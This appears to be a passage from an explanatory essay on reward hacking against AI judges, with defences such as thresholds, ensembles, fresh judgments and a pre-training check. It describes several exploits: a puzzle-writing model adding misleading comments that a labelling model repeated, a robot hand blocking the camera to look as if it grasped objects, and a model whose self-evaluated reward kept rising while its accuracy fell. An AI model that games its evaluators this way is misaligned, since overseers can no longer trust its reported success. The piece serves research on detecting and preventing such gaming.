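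*AI Finds A Way* describes an example from ACES, a 2024 system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The aim was to fill an archive with puzzles for every combination of skills. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that described simple code as needing sophisticated skills. The second model repeated these descriptions in its labels, so the archive seemed varied when it wasn't. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model the code without the comments.

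Appearances can fool human judges too. In a 2017 experiment also described in *AI Finds A Way*, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and chose the clips that looked most like grasping. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge solved the problem.

Both fixes gave the judge better evidence of what had happened. For an exploring agent, the safest arrangement is to take captions from a source the agent can't edit and to keep the agent's own account out of the judge's input. Excluding that account also removes any useful information in it, such as the reason for an unusual action.

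This separation isn't possible when the text is the product. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained on school mathematics problems with its own evaluations of its solutions as the reward. Its accuracy improved at first, but with longer training accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, so a short test would have missed the decline.

### Thresholds, ensembles and fresh judgments

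Preventing the Oracle trick required a better success check, because the judge had not made the mistake. When the judge is at fault, designers have mainly tried setting thresholds, using several judges at once, and collecting new judgments during training.

A threshold removes rewards for events with low or uncertain scores. Motif's threshold reduces noise, but it keeps the upper half of the scores, which includes the overrated messages. It also removes useful penalties. Messages about kicking the pet kitten had some of the lowest scores, which would have lowered the agent's reward if the threshold hadn't removed them.

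The threshold that Guo and colleagues used for robot videos rejected many false successes, presumably because the model's confidence in them was low. Robometer made its mistakes about drawers with higher confidence. Its published training method ends an attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In one set of drawer attempts, the estimate passed 0.6 in 89 percent of wrong-drawer failures but only 73 percent of successes.

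An ensemble combines the scores of several judges, so an event wins undeserved approval only if more than one judge overrates it. How much this helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. The earlier example, with 1/λ at 10, used one judge that overrates one event in a thousand. In a stricter version, the agent earns a reward only if three such judges all approve.

| Judges | Events that fool all of them, before training | Share of the agent's behaviour after training |
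|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.1% | 96% |
| Three judges that share a tenth of their mistakes | about 0.01% | about 69% |
| Three judges with independent mistakes | 0.0000001% | 0.002% |

Real judges seem closer to the second case than to the third. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles of reward models for language models reduced reward hacking but failed to prevent several real exploits. It also points out that models that differ only in their final training may have the same weaknesses from their shared pretraining. More recently, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* tested an ensemble of language-model evaluators. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but late in training it again kept rising while accuracy fell. The model had apparently found answers that all the evaluators scored highly.

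New judgments from the language model can correct the distilled reward model's mistakes about unfamiliar events. Motif's reward model never changes, so if it overrates a kind of message missing from its training data, the agent can exploit that error indefinitely. In ONI, the system by Zheng and colleagues, the judge keeps evaluating captions from the agent's own games. ONI-classification may overrate a new caption at first, but the judge's verdict can then correct it. ONI-retrieval avoids this error because it looks up verdicts instead of predicting them.

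Neither version corrects the judge's mistakes, because both keep its first judgment of each caption even when the agent begins to produce that caption unusually often. Repeating the prompt would probably produce the same answer if the mistake came from a consistent bias, such as one toward long messages. The second judgment would need something new, such as the events before and after the caption, a different model or a person's opinion. ONI's results in NetHack don't show whether its fresh judgments reduced exploitation.

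Luo and colleagues propose checking the judge against the agent's own behaviour before training starts. Designers record attempts by the untrained agent, label the failures that look like progress, and compare the judge's average score for them with its average for the attempts they could replace. If the deceptive failures score higher, training will probably make them more common. The check was right in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues applied it, and in seven they made the prediction before training. It required labelling 120 to 512 attempts, compared with the 5,040 attempts in a single training run.

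When the check predicted trouble, training more gently only slowed the growth of wrong-drawer failures. Changing the images given to the judge worked better. After each attempt, the researchers moved every object that the instruction didn't name back to its original position in the simulator, rendered new images and had Robometer score those instead. The upper drawer then appeared in its starting position, however far the robot had pulled it. On the untrained robot's attempts, this cut the average score for wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new average of 0.27 for all attempts. Robots trained this way did about as well as those trained on the simulator's own reward, with almost no increase in wrong-drawer failures.

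That repair depends on an instruction that names the right object, and a freely exploring agent has no such instruction. The check is easier to adapt. Researchers could take a few hundred messages from an untrained NetHack agent's games, have experienced players mark the useless ones, and see which of those the reward model scores above average. The message "It's a wall" would probably be among them. Researchers would need to repeat the check during training, because the first sample can't include tricks that the agent learns only after it gets good at surviving, such as eating the yellow mold.
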